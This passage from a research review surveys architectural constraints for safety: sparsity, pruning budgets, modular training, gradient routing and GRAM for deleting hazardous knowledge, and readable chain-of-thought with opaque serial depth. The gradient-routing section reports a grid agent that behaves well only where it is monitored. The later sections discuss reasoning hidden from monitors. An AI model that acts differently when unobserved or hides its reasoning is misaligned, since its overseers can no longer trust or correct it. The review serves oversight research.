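Draye and colleagues found that sparse attention raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.04, while Gao and colleagues found that sparse weights required at least 100 times the compute. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that the targeted constraint has a much smaller penalty. Draye and colleagues remove connections between tokens, which depend on the text, whereas Gao and colleagues remove weights, which are the same for every text. Gao and colleagues also train their models from scratch, while Draye and colleagues start with finished models and do not count the compute used to train them originally. The circuits are also on different scales. Gao and colleagues count individual weights, whereas a single attention head in GPT-2 contains nearly 200,000 of them.

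The starting point alone can make a large difference. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a trained weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, chosen to change the layer's output as little as possible. A row of new units sits between A and B, and each unit reads from a few channels and writes to a few others.

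They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, leaving about 27 million nonzero weights, and then fine-tuned those weights. The loss was 3.44 after 21 million tokens of text. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 but needed 2.9 billion tokens. The 21 million tokens don't include GPT-2's original training, but a developer who already has a dense model has already done that training. A more serious limitation is that only about 68% of the weights were zero. The method may not work nearly as well at the 99.9% sparsity of the most extreme models from Gao and colleagues.

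On two of four tasks, the converted model and the one trained from scratch had circuits of similar size. On the other two, deleting the circuits from the model trained from scratch hardly hurt its performance or even improved it, so those circuits can't have been necessary. Deleting the converted model's circuits did reduce its performance.

Yan and colleagues also applied the method to one matrix at a time, and the loss stayed close to the original without fine-tuning. When they replaced all 48 matrices, small errors accumulated from layer to layer and the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning reduced it to 3.44, which removed much of the extra loss from the broader constraint.

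A controlled comparison would start from one trained model, make only the attention sparse in one copy and all the weights sparse in another, and measure the circuits for the same tasks in the same units. Yan et al. and Draye et al. both used GPT-2, and two of their tasks overlap, but their methods and units differ.

### Uniform and uneven pruning budgets

Pruning research has made more tightly controlled comparisons. Pruning deletes weights from a trained model so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. Researchers can either delete the same share of weights from every layer or give each layer its own budget (the share of weights it keeps) while deleting the same total.

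Suppose a network has two equally large layers. Deleting a share s of the first layer raises the loss by s², and deleting the same share of the second raises it by 4s². To remove half of all the weights, the two shares must add up to 1. Deleting half of each layer raises the loss by 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The best choice is to delete 80% of the first layer and 20% of the second, which raises the loss by 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Reversing these shares raises it by 0.04 + 2.56 = 2.60, more than twice as much as deleting half of each. If the layers are equally sensitive, the uniform rule is best.

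*Maximum Redundancy Pruning* (2025) finds that the most sensitive layer in a model is typically more than twice as sensitive to pruning as the least sensitive one.

*GroupMask* (2026) reports one of the cleanest tests, comparing two versions that differ only in whether every layer loses 50% of its weights or training chooses the share each layer loses. Learning the shares lowered perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) from 10.02 to 8.30. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 45.5% to 49.6%, although accuracy fell on one task.

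The advantage of uneven sparsity across layers depends on how many weights a developer removes. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) compares several rules for setting each layer's sparsity on LLaMA-7B, including ATP, which the paper proposes, and LAMP, an older rule that also sets uneven budgets.

| Weights removed | Perplexity, uniform | Perplexity, ATP | Perplexity, LAMP |
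|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.26 | 7.05 | 7.57 |
| 60% | 10.63 | 9.25 | 12.86 |
| 70% | 84.52 | 20.16 | 185.52 |
| 80% | 5,889 | 177 | 15,648 |

With 50% of the weights removed, uniform and uneven budgets perform about the same. At 70%, ATP's uneven budgets cut perplexity by three quarters compared with uniform ones, but LAMP's more than double it. At 80%, every version is too damaged to be useful. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) finds that uniform budgets are competitive with uneven ones on models that reason at length when only 10% or 20% of the weights are removed.

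Poorly chosen budgets can do much worse than uniform ones. In *PALS* (2026), which removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, perplexity was 12.92 with uniform budgets, 10.96 with budgets based on unusually large activations, 24 with random budgets, and 47 with budgets based on gradients. On the newer LLaMA-3-8B, uneven budgets helped little, perhaps because its layers are about equally important.

Setting sparsity budgets by whole layer may also be too coarse. *Dynamic Hybrid Sparse Pruning via Fine-grained Sensitivity Allocation for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a regular, hardware-friendly pattern that removes four of every eight weights on average. Under this pattern, one existing method of setting budgets by layer gave a perplexity of 8.58, no better than the 8.57 from a uniform budget. In a separate test, giving each matrix its own budget gave 7.90, while two finer-grained methods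 that kept the same budget for every matrix both stayed above 9.3. The learned budgets in *GroupMask* also varied within layers. About half of their variation was between types of matrix, and the attention matrices in deep layers got much smaller budgets than the MLP matrices. This is some evidence that attention tolerates more sparsity than the MLP layers, although it concerns weights rather than connections between tokens.

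These experiments show that at high sparsity, well-chosen uneven budgets preserve more performance for the same number of deleted weights, but not for the same gain in interpretability. An uneven rule preserves performance by leaving the most sensitive layers dense, and those may be the layers a safety researcher most needs to understand. Uneven budgets also constrain every layer, so they are less selective than a constraint on attention alone.

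### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Since sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also propose using them to study dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and place a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge is a pair of maps that translate one model's activations into the other's. Training penalises translation errors. It also runs the first layers of one model and the remaining layers of the other, and penalises predictions that differ from the dense model's.

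Researchers first found a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark. On a string that opened with a double mark, they changed the channel to indicate a single mark and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a similar test of whether a line of code should end in a colon. Both tests used a four-layer dense model, so the results are far from explaining how a frontier system works.

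Reproducing everything a frontier model does would take far too much compute, so Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important set of texts, such as examples of deception, refusal or goal-seeking. The constraint would still be uniform across the sparse model, but the method would target particular tasks, and the dense model would keep its full capability because it would not change.

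They did not test this proposal, and it depends heavily on the choice of texts. The circuits Drori extracted from sentences about one man and one woman worked well on those sentences but often failed when both people had the same gender. A sparse model trained only on known examples of deception could likewise match the dense model on those examples while working differently. Researchers would have to check the match on kinds of deception left out of training.

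## Splitting the whole network into modules or isolating chosen knowledge

A sparsity rule limits how many connections a network has but not where they go, so a sparse network can still be hard to separate into parts. A modularity constraint keeps the connections within groups of neurons and removes those between groups. If the groups hardly interact, people can study each one separately. If one group holds dangerous knowledge, a developer can delete it. Some researchers divide a whole network this way, and others set aside a small part for one chosen subject.

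### Penalising connections between clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, sort the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix into k clusters and measure how much of the matrix stays within them:

C = sum of w² over the weights within clusters / sum of w² over all weights

Suppose there are two equal clusters, so that half of the weights lie within clusters and half between them. If every weight within a cluster is 3 and every weight between clusters is 1, C is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. In a matrix with no such structure, C is about 1/k. Training minimises

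prediction loss − λ × C

where λ sets how strongly training favours separate clusters. This clusterability loss is a soft constraint, since it discourages connections between clusters but does not forbid them. Golechha and colleagues simply cut each layer into equal blocks, because choosing the clusters more carefully brought no lasting advantage. In Pythia-70m, C with four clusters rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two rounds of fine-tuning.

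They describe the capability cost mostly in words. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) perfectly with all its matrices fully clustered, and the image classifiers lost no accuracy. But the language model Gemma-1B did worse on chemistry questions when clustered than when unclustered. In GPT-2 and Pythia, they clustered only the MLP matrices, so attention could still mix information from different clusters.

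The main benefit was smaller circuits. On CIFAR-10, the circuits for recognising each class had on average 61% more parameters in the unclustered network than in the clustered one. By the paper's count, only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters connect different clusters. Removing them could not by itself account for the difference, so the rest of the network must have reorganised.

Golechha and colleagues tested whether clusters specialise by running the network with only one cluster switched on, and then with one cluster switched off. On CIFAR-10, one cluster was sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. However, arbitrary blocks of neurons in the ordinary network also specialised in certain classes. In Gemma, they found hardly any specialisation by type of chemistry problem, with or without the penalty. The GPT-2 results are hard to use because the main text and an appendix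 give opposite interpretations of the same figure.

The lack of extra specialisation is unsurprising, since the formula for C contains nothing about the data. A network could store facts about viruses in all four clusters and still have a C of 1. A developer who wanted to delete those facts would have to search every cluster.

Older methods have the same limitation. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) describes a training method modelled on the brain, where long connections use more energy and space. The method gives each neuron a position and adds to the loss the length of every connection times the size of its weight. It also occasionally swaps neurons within a layer when this shortens the connections, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%. On modular addition, the network formed three modules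 that are easily visible in a diagram. But the modules worked together in a way that somewhat resembled voting, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so a visible module is not necessarily safe to delete.

Even a cheap modularity penalty can become expensive in combination with another constraint. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, trained small networks on shrunken images of digits, with and without a penalty on connections between clusters, and with and without pruning 90% of the weights. Averaged over ten runs, test accuracy was:

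| | No pruning | 90% of weights pruned |
|---|---|---|
| No clustering penalty | 95.7% | 93.4% |
| Clustering penalty | 95.9% | 89.6% |

The penalty alone barely changed accuracy, and pruning alone lowered it by 2.3 points. Together they lowered it by 6.1 points, so testing each constraint alone would have underestimated their combined effect, as with the two caps in the toy problem.

### Experts that save compute

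Many large language models already have a modular structure, for economic reasons. A mixture-of-experts model has many MLPs, called experts, in a layer where an ordinary (dense) transformer has one. A small learned router sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. If a layer has 64 experts of equal size and uses 2 per token, each token passes through only 1/32 of that layer's expert weights. The model can therefore store far more than a dense model that uses the same compute, so this form of modularity improves capability rather than reducing it.

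An expert that held all the model's knowledge of virology and nothing else would also be useful for safety. But the router is trained to lower the prediction loss and usually also to spread tokens evenly, and neither objective requires sorting text by subject. Roland and colleagues cite evidence that tokens from one task tend to go to a small set of experts, but also that learned routers do not reliably separate domains. This tendency may be enough for choosing which experts to fine-tune, but deleting experts requires a cleaner separation, because the same experts may serve harmless tasks and the remaining ones may hold part of the dangerous knowledge.

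An expert becomes a useful target when people decide what it should learn. DEMix, which has one module per domain, lets them do this by replacing the learned router with labels. Gradient routing also uses labels but doesn't require dividing the whole network into modules.

### Deciding where a network learns

Training works backwards from the error at the output to find how each weight should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block this learning signal along some routes, depending on which example produced it. If a value v in the network feeds into later values u, the signal that reaches v is

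signal at v = sum over u of α × (signal at u) × (change in u per unit change in v)

The mask α constrains the flow of information during training, and the developer chooses it for each kind of data. Ordinary training sets α to 1 everywhere. Setting it to 0 along a route stops an example from teaching the network anything through that route, though the network still processes the example normally.

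The simplest demonstration used a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. Training routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other 16, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. A separate decoder trained on only the second 16 numbers could redraw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same blur every time. The data alone did not cause this separation, since a network trained on only one set of digits could reconstruct the other set quite well.

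In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the learning signal for the token "California" to one channel of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that channel included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed the learning signal for those tokens. Adding a number to the channel made the model write about California.

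They call this spread to related material absorption, and propose an explanation. Routing a few examples to a region creates features there that are useful for a wider subject. Those features also help predict related text that nobody labelled. This reduces the error on that text, so training is less likely to produce the same features in the rest of the network.

Absorption matters because labels are never complete. Methods for removing knowledge are usually compared with data filtering, which leaves unwanted documents out of training. Filtering doesn't change the architecture, and the model cannot reveal what it never learned. But the model learns as much from every document the filter misses as it would have without a filter. With absorption, what the model learns from a missed document may still go mainly into the part that the developer will delete.

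Cloud and colleagues compared filtering, gradient routing and DEMix on children's stories, trying to remove a model's knowledge of stories about forests and trees. Filtering was the most robust method when all such stories were labelled. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge, but its performance on the other stories fell in proportion to how much data was routed. DEMix showed no absorption, and deleting its forest expert failed to remove the knowledge when any labels were missing. This fits the proposed explanation, because DEMix runs only one expert per layer at a time, so the forest expert never helps process an unlabelled story.

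The method was much less precise on a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLP layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary text. They then repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text and tried to restore its knowledge of hazardous biology with two examples. The loss ended 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text, so the effect was selective only after the repair.

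Gradient routing can also isolate a behaviour. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to a diamond and avoid a ghost on a grid. They could check which one it reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares they were monitoring. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid monitored ghosts and seek out nearby unmonitored ones. They then gave the network two experts, and in monitored episodes they updated only the expert for the square the agent had reached. Using the diamond expert alone produced the intended behaviour even without monitoring. This agent did about as well with 5% of squares monitored as the other methods did with 30%. The environment is tiny, but the experiment suggests the method might apply to motives as well as facts.

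### Selective gradient masking

SGTM, the method that Shilov and colleagues introduced in December 2025, refines gradient routing. They tested it by training a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and trying to remove its knowledge of biology. In every layer, they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for that subject. What happened next depended on the text:

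| Text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole network | Only the reserved parts |
| A random 10% of the other articles | All but the reserved parts | All but the reserved parts |
| The remaining articles, treated as unlabelled | The whole network | The whole network |

The first rule puts biology knowledge in the reserved parts of the network, and the second trains the rest of the network to work without those parts. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

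Earlier versions of gradient routing blocked the learning signal as it passed back through the network, which also distorted the signal reaching other parts. Shilov and colleagues instead compute every update normally and discard the unwanted ones at the end. This change had a large effect on performance. With the older version, the fully trained Wikipedia model performed about as well as a model trained on filtered data did after 20% of its training.

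The experiment compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Both filtered models trained for as long as the others, with extra articles on the remaining subjects replacing those removed. The figures show how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss, so a high figure is desirable for biology, the knowledge being removed, but undesirable for everything else.

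| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% to 6% |

The 6% slowdown on general knowledge understates the loss in two ways. It compares SGTM with an unfiltered model, but the weakly filtered model did better on general knowledge. Compared with that model, SGTM wasted roughly 14% of its compute. The slowdown is also much larger in subjects close to biology, at 38% for medicine, chemistry and the environment. Some of this is inevitable, because biology articles help a model learn medicine. Unlabelled biology in medical articles may also have ended up in the reserved parts and been removed with them.

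To test whether the knowledge was gone, Shilov and colleagues trained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model had. The SGTM model needed 92 million biology tokens, compared with 85 million for the weakly filtered model and 92 million for the strictly filtered one, so SGTM was about as hard to undo as filtering. RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of unwanted subjects, was much easier to undo, taking only 13 million tokens. When compared with filtered models that started from the same loss on general knowledge, the SGTM model at first recovered biology faster than the weakly filtered one, which suggests that part of the removal was superficial.

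The argument for SGTM over filtering therefore depends on how SGTM handles labeling mistakes. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a bilingual model with 64 million parameters. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as the second number divided by the first, here about 0.7%. Under filtering it is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from the text the filter misses. Leakage fell as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

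Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring which weights each language would change without masks. Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, as the explanation predicts, but both languages changed the other weights by similar amounts. They suspect that the direction of these changes, which they did not measure, also matters.

SGTM has another drawback for developers who want to keep the knowledge for trusted users. Even before deletion, the Wikipedia model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%, because so few weights had been allowed to learn it. With more reserved neurons and looser masks, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after. A developer can therefore get a more capable full model by accepting less complete removal.

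### Modules for several subjects

GRAM, from July 2026, is built to provide both versions. In each MLP layer, the removable modules, one per specialised subject, add their outputs to that of the shared core:

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where h is the input to the layer and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core also includes everything outside the MLP layers, such as attention and the embeddings.

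On general text, the core runs and learns. In some batches, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core learns to work both with and without modules. On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module learns from every batch, but the core learns only with a fixed probability. The other modules neither run nor learn. When the model is in use, the developer turns on the modules that a given user is allowed to use and turns off or deletes the rest.

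Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on children's stories with a model of 26 million parameters, using four of the 48 topics as the specialised subjects. The table gives compute ratios, where 1 means the model performs as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. LoRA adds small trainable adapters to a frozen model.

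| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The results of GRAM and filtering differ by no more than the margin of error. But GRAM needed only one training run for all five combinations of topics, while filtering needed a separate run for each. Retraining a MaxEnt model on a few stories restores nearly all the removed knowledge, although its results look acceptable before then.

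A developer can trade isolation against capability by changing how often the core learns from specialised text. The ratio on general stories rose from 0.90 when the core never learned from this text to 0.97 when it always did, and the ratio on removed topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89. The core therefore benefits from the specialised text, but what it learns from that text remains after deletion.

The other probability, that a module runs on general text, must also be chosen carefully. When modules never ran on general text, the core scored 0.98 alone but only 0.87 with a module switched on. When one always ran, the core came to depend on it and scored 0.79 alone. Intermediate settings gave about 0.93 with or without a module.

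The core ratio stayed at about 0.88 as the number of specialised topics rose from 4 to 20, so adding modules did little harm and does not explain the drop from 0.94. A likelier cause is that these runs devoted 20% of the training text to specialised topics, compared with about 8% if the topics were equally common. Removal weakened somewhat as the number of topics grew, because each module had less text to learn from.

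### Virology, computer security and missing labels

In a larger experiment with more realistic subjects, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed, with a fifth of the training compute.

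LoRA did about as well at this size. In this version, Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained an adapter for each subject. The adapters resemble GRAM's modules, and swapping one for the other made little difference in a test at 100 million parameters. The timing of the specialised training did matter. GRAM's modules, which train alongside the core, worked as well together as they did singly, although the model had never run with all of them on during training. Performance generally got worse with several LoRA adapters on at once. This matters if different users need different sets of subjects, since four modules can be on or off in 16 combinations. LoRA is a serious and simpler alternative for a developer who needs only one subject at a time, at least when there is little specialised text.

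The results differed much more when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from a 400-million-parameter model's training data. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general, so the model learned the forbidden subjects from it and scored 0.85 on them. GRAM ran and trained all parts of the network on unlabelled text, and scored 0.60 on those subjects after deletion. On general text it scored 0.96, against 0.99 for filtering. This is the strongest evidence that isolating knowledge can be better than leaving it out, and it agrees with the findings of Cloud and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues on other data.

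Removal also seems to improve with scale. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, those trained with GRAM, LoRA or filtering fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed subjects but stayed close to it on general text. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model predicts virology papers mostly from its general knowledge of English, which filtering doesn't remove, while a larger model benefits more from facts about viruses and so is hurt more by their removal. However, the results at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters come from single runs.

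Part of GRAM's measured compute penalty comes from how Roland and colleagues accumulated corrections between weight updates, which also lowered the baseline's ratio in their check at 200 million parameters. In most runs, all the batches in a group followed the same routing rule. When the researchers instead mixed the kinds of text within each group and kept each module's corrections separate, GRAM's ratio rose from 0.94 to 0.99 on general text and from 0.75 to 1.11 on the subjects it kept, while removal stayed the same. The ordinary model gained about as much on general text, so GRAM's compute penalty there was only about 1% when both trained the same way, though this was also a single run.

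### What isolation requires

All of these methods need labels before training starts. Absorption reduces the need to label every document, but someone still has to name the subject and find a good sample of it. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model, there is no module containing it to delete, and creating one means training again. Examples of a tendency to deceive are also much harder to collect than papers about viruses. Among these cases, only the work with the grid agent isolated a behaviour, and that required knowing for certain, at least some of the time, which square the agent had reached.

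Some knowledge may be impossible to isolate. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of what a person needs to know to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so deleting a narrow module would leave most of it in the core, while deleting a broad one would also remove useful biology. They suggest that a developer could also keep a module and monitor when it becomes active, to see when the model is using that knowledge. Shilov and colleagues expect that an attacker could get around deletion by supplying the missing facts in the prompt, as attackers can with models trained on filtered data.

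Nobody has tested how GRAM interacts with instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues say this tuning could strengthen or weaken the separation. This is a serious gap because the public uses models only after such training. The language experiments all measure loss, and none shows that a model has become unable to help with a dangerous task.

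No experiment compares a clusterability loss with gradient routing on the same goal. Golechha and colleagues wanted smaller circuits and did not try to remove any knowledge, while Roland and colleagues did not measure circuits. A fair test would train one model with each method on the same labelled text, delete the part of each model most responsible for virology, and compare general performance when the same amount of virology knowledge has been removed. A clusterability loss would probably do badly because it does not push virology knowledge into one cluster, though this is a prediction.

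The closest thing to a direct comparison is a test on children's stories of DEMix, which divides every MLP layer completely, and GRAM, which separates only the chosen topics. DEMix did far worse, even on general stories. Roland and colleagues blame its lack of a shared core. That explains its low scores on rare topics better than its low score on general stories, which made up most of the training data. Some other feature of DEMix's design or tuning probably contributed, so the gap likely exaggerates how much performance a model must lose when the whole network is divided.

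## Reasoning that must pass through readable text

Deleting a module requires knowing in advance what a model should not know. A developer who can't specify the danger can instead try reading the model's reasoning as it works. This is possible today largely because the architecture of language models requires them to write out long reasoning in words. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warn that the ability to do this may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

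### Why long reasoning has to be written down

A transformer produces each token in one forward pass, a single trip through its layers from bottom to top. During a pass, information can move up from one layer to the next, or sideways when an attention head reads from an earlier position. A sideways move also uses a layer, because the head adds what it reads to the stream that enters the next layer. Information can't move down, so a result computed in layer 30 can't reach layer 5, at this position or any later one, until the model has turned it into a token and that token has entered at the bottom of the next pass.

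Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and there is no shortcut. If a model with 30 layers can do one step per layer, it can do at most 30 steps in a pass. To finish, it has to write down at least three intermediate results and start again from each. A wider model could do more such calculations at once, but it would still be limited to 30 steps of each per pass.

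Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems are easy to solve one step at a time but impossible to solve in a few steps, even with a great deal of parallel work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one version of planning is such a problem, which suggests that a model would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

The text is therefore a uniform constraint on serial computation because it limits every calculation in the network, whatever the subject. Nobody added it to transformers for safety. Keeping it means giving up whatever capability a model might gain by feeding its internal vectors straight back to the bottom layer, a form of latent reasoning.

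### Opaque serial depth

The number of layers is a poor measure of how much a model can work out without writing, because "layer" has no fixed meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth instead. They break a network's computation into gates that either combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function such as ReLU to a single number. Circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Adding n numbers requires a depth of log₂ n, rounded up, because the gates can add many pairs in parallel.

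Their simplest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise it only to 11, because the extra neurons work in parallel.

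Many different circuits can compute the same function f, so the definition takes the shallowest:

depth(f) = minimum, over circuits that compute f, of the longest path in the circuit

The number of gates must grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of weights. Without this limit, an enormous lookup table could make a long calculation count as a shallow one. Finding the minimum is probably intractable, but any circuit that computes f gives an upper bound on it.

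Applying this to a language model means choosing which points in the computation count as interpretable, normally the input and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is then the greatest depth between one interpretable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer, that is the depth of one forward pass, no matter how long the chain of thought is.

For the open models of Google's Gemma 3 family, the bounds depend slightly on T, the number of tokens in the text:

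| Model | Bound | At maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth, and doubling the length of the text adds 8 or 20 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a bound in seconds. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand-calculated ones. Its results also suggest that mixture-of-experts models are shallower than dense ones.

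### Architectures that bypass the text

The differences between architectures are much larger than those between sizes of transformer. In this table, L is the number of layers, D the width of the activations, T the number of tokens and T_cot the number of reasoning steps:

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
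| Transformer with latent reasoning | L × T_cot × (log T + log D) |
| Model with unreadable persistent memory | no limit set by L, T or D |

A recurrent network passes a hidden state from each token to the next within the same layer. Moving to the next token therefore doesn't use up a layer, so an opaque path can run through the whole text. With latent reasoning, the path can also return from the top layer to the bottom at every step. If Gemma 3 27B took 1,000 latent steps, its bound would rise from about 12,000 to about 12 million. Persistent memory is worse still if it stores activations, because a model can read an old entry, process it further and save the result for the next conversation.

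These bounds depend heavily on which points count as interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede is a matter of judgement.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, from November 2026, tries to settle that question with a rule that developers can apply before training. A point counts as a readable bottleneck if it meets three conditions. Pretraining must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as prose or code. Developers must not have added new kinds of output, such as tokens with no meaning in any language. They also must not have modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its own activations.

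This version also allows more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can often do several operations. The bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 under this version, less than half the earlier figure for the same model. Depths can therefore be compared only when they are calculated under the same definition.

By this measure, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, Redwood Research expects depth to grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token, could increase depth much faster. Running 60 layers twice gives the same depth as running 120 layers once, and a developer could run those 60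 layers 20 times.

A strict limit on depth would still need exceptions. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets 12,200 steps of depth from repeatedly rescaling small tables of 16 numbers. These operations have no learned weights and could hardly contain a hidden plan, so Redwood treats the high figure as a flaw in the definition.

### A diffusion model with a readable bottleneck

DiffusionGemma, a Google model released in 2026, allows a more direct test of what a model loses under the constraint. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises them all together, up to 48 times, instead of writing one token after another. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, an average of the embeddings of all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. These averages are vectors, not readable text.

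*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the model has an opaque serial depth of 608,016 if the material between revisions counts as unreadable. This is 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which cuts the depth to about a third. If the material counts as readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

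To find out which figure is fairer, they restricted the vectors while the model was running. One version kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, and another kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. Both scored as well as the unmodified model on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Even in the first revisions, over 85% of the tokens kept under the 3% rule matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the final text.

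This experiment directly compares the same model with and without the constraint, and the constraint did not measurably reduce its capability. However, DiffusionGemma's design already pushes its vectors towards the embeddings of real tokens. Engels and colleagues warn that other training methods, including large amounts of reinforcement learning (training by reward), could make the vectors of future models much harder to read. DiffusionGemma still has a high depth under Redwood's rule, because ordinary pretraining does not give meaning to a mixture of several embeddings. The experiment is good evidence that little is hidden between this model's revisions, but Redwood's stricter rule is safer for judging a model that nobody has trained yet.

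Readable states also don't guarantee that people can follow the reasoning. When Engels and colleagues asked the model to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before explaining its answer, it first wrote 9. It then filled in the explanation and went back to change the answer to 8. The finished text doesn't show that the model settled on its answer after writing the explanation.

In another task, the model had to continue a number sequence but replace the last digit of any number ending in 3 with "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers and only then replaced it, so the final text lacked a digit that the calculation had needed. Even so, monitoring only the final text was about as informative for DiffusionGemma as for Gemma 4 on a standard set of tests. This may be partly because the model writes long answers as many canvases, one after another.

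### What readable reasoning costs

There is good reason to expect that making a model reason through text will hurt its performance. Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from 262,144 (2^18) possibilities, so a token carries at most 18 bits. The vector it comes from has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits, about a thousand times as many. Later positions can still read much of this information through attention, but they can't return it to the lower layers.

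Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested the alternative in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Their method, COCONUT, feeds the final vector of one pass into the start of the next. They trained the small model GPT-2 to reason either in text or in vectors:

| Task | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, latent | Tokens, text | Tokens, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 42.9% | 34.1% | 25 | 8 |
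| Logic puzzles that need search (ProsQA) | 77.5% | 97.0% | 49 | 14 |

Text was better for arithmetic and much worse for the puzzles. The two versions didn't use equal compute, since the latent one took about a third as many steps. More steps might or might not have improved its arithmetic. GPT-2 is also so small that the results are weak evidence about current models.

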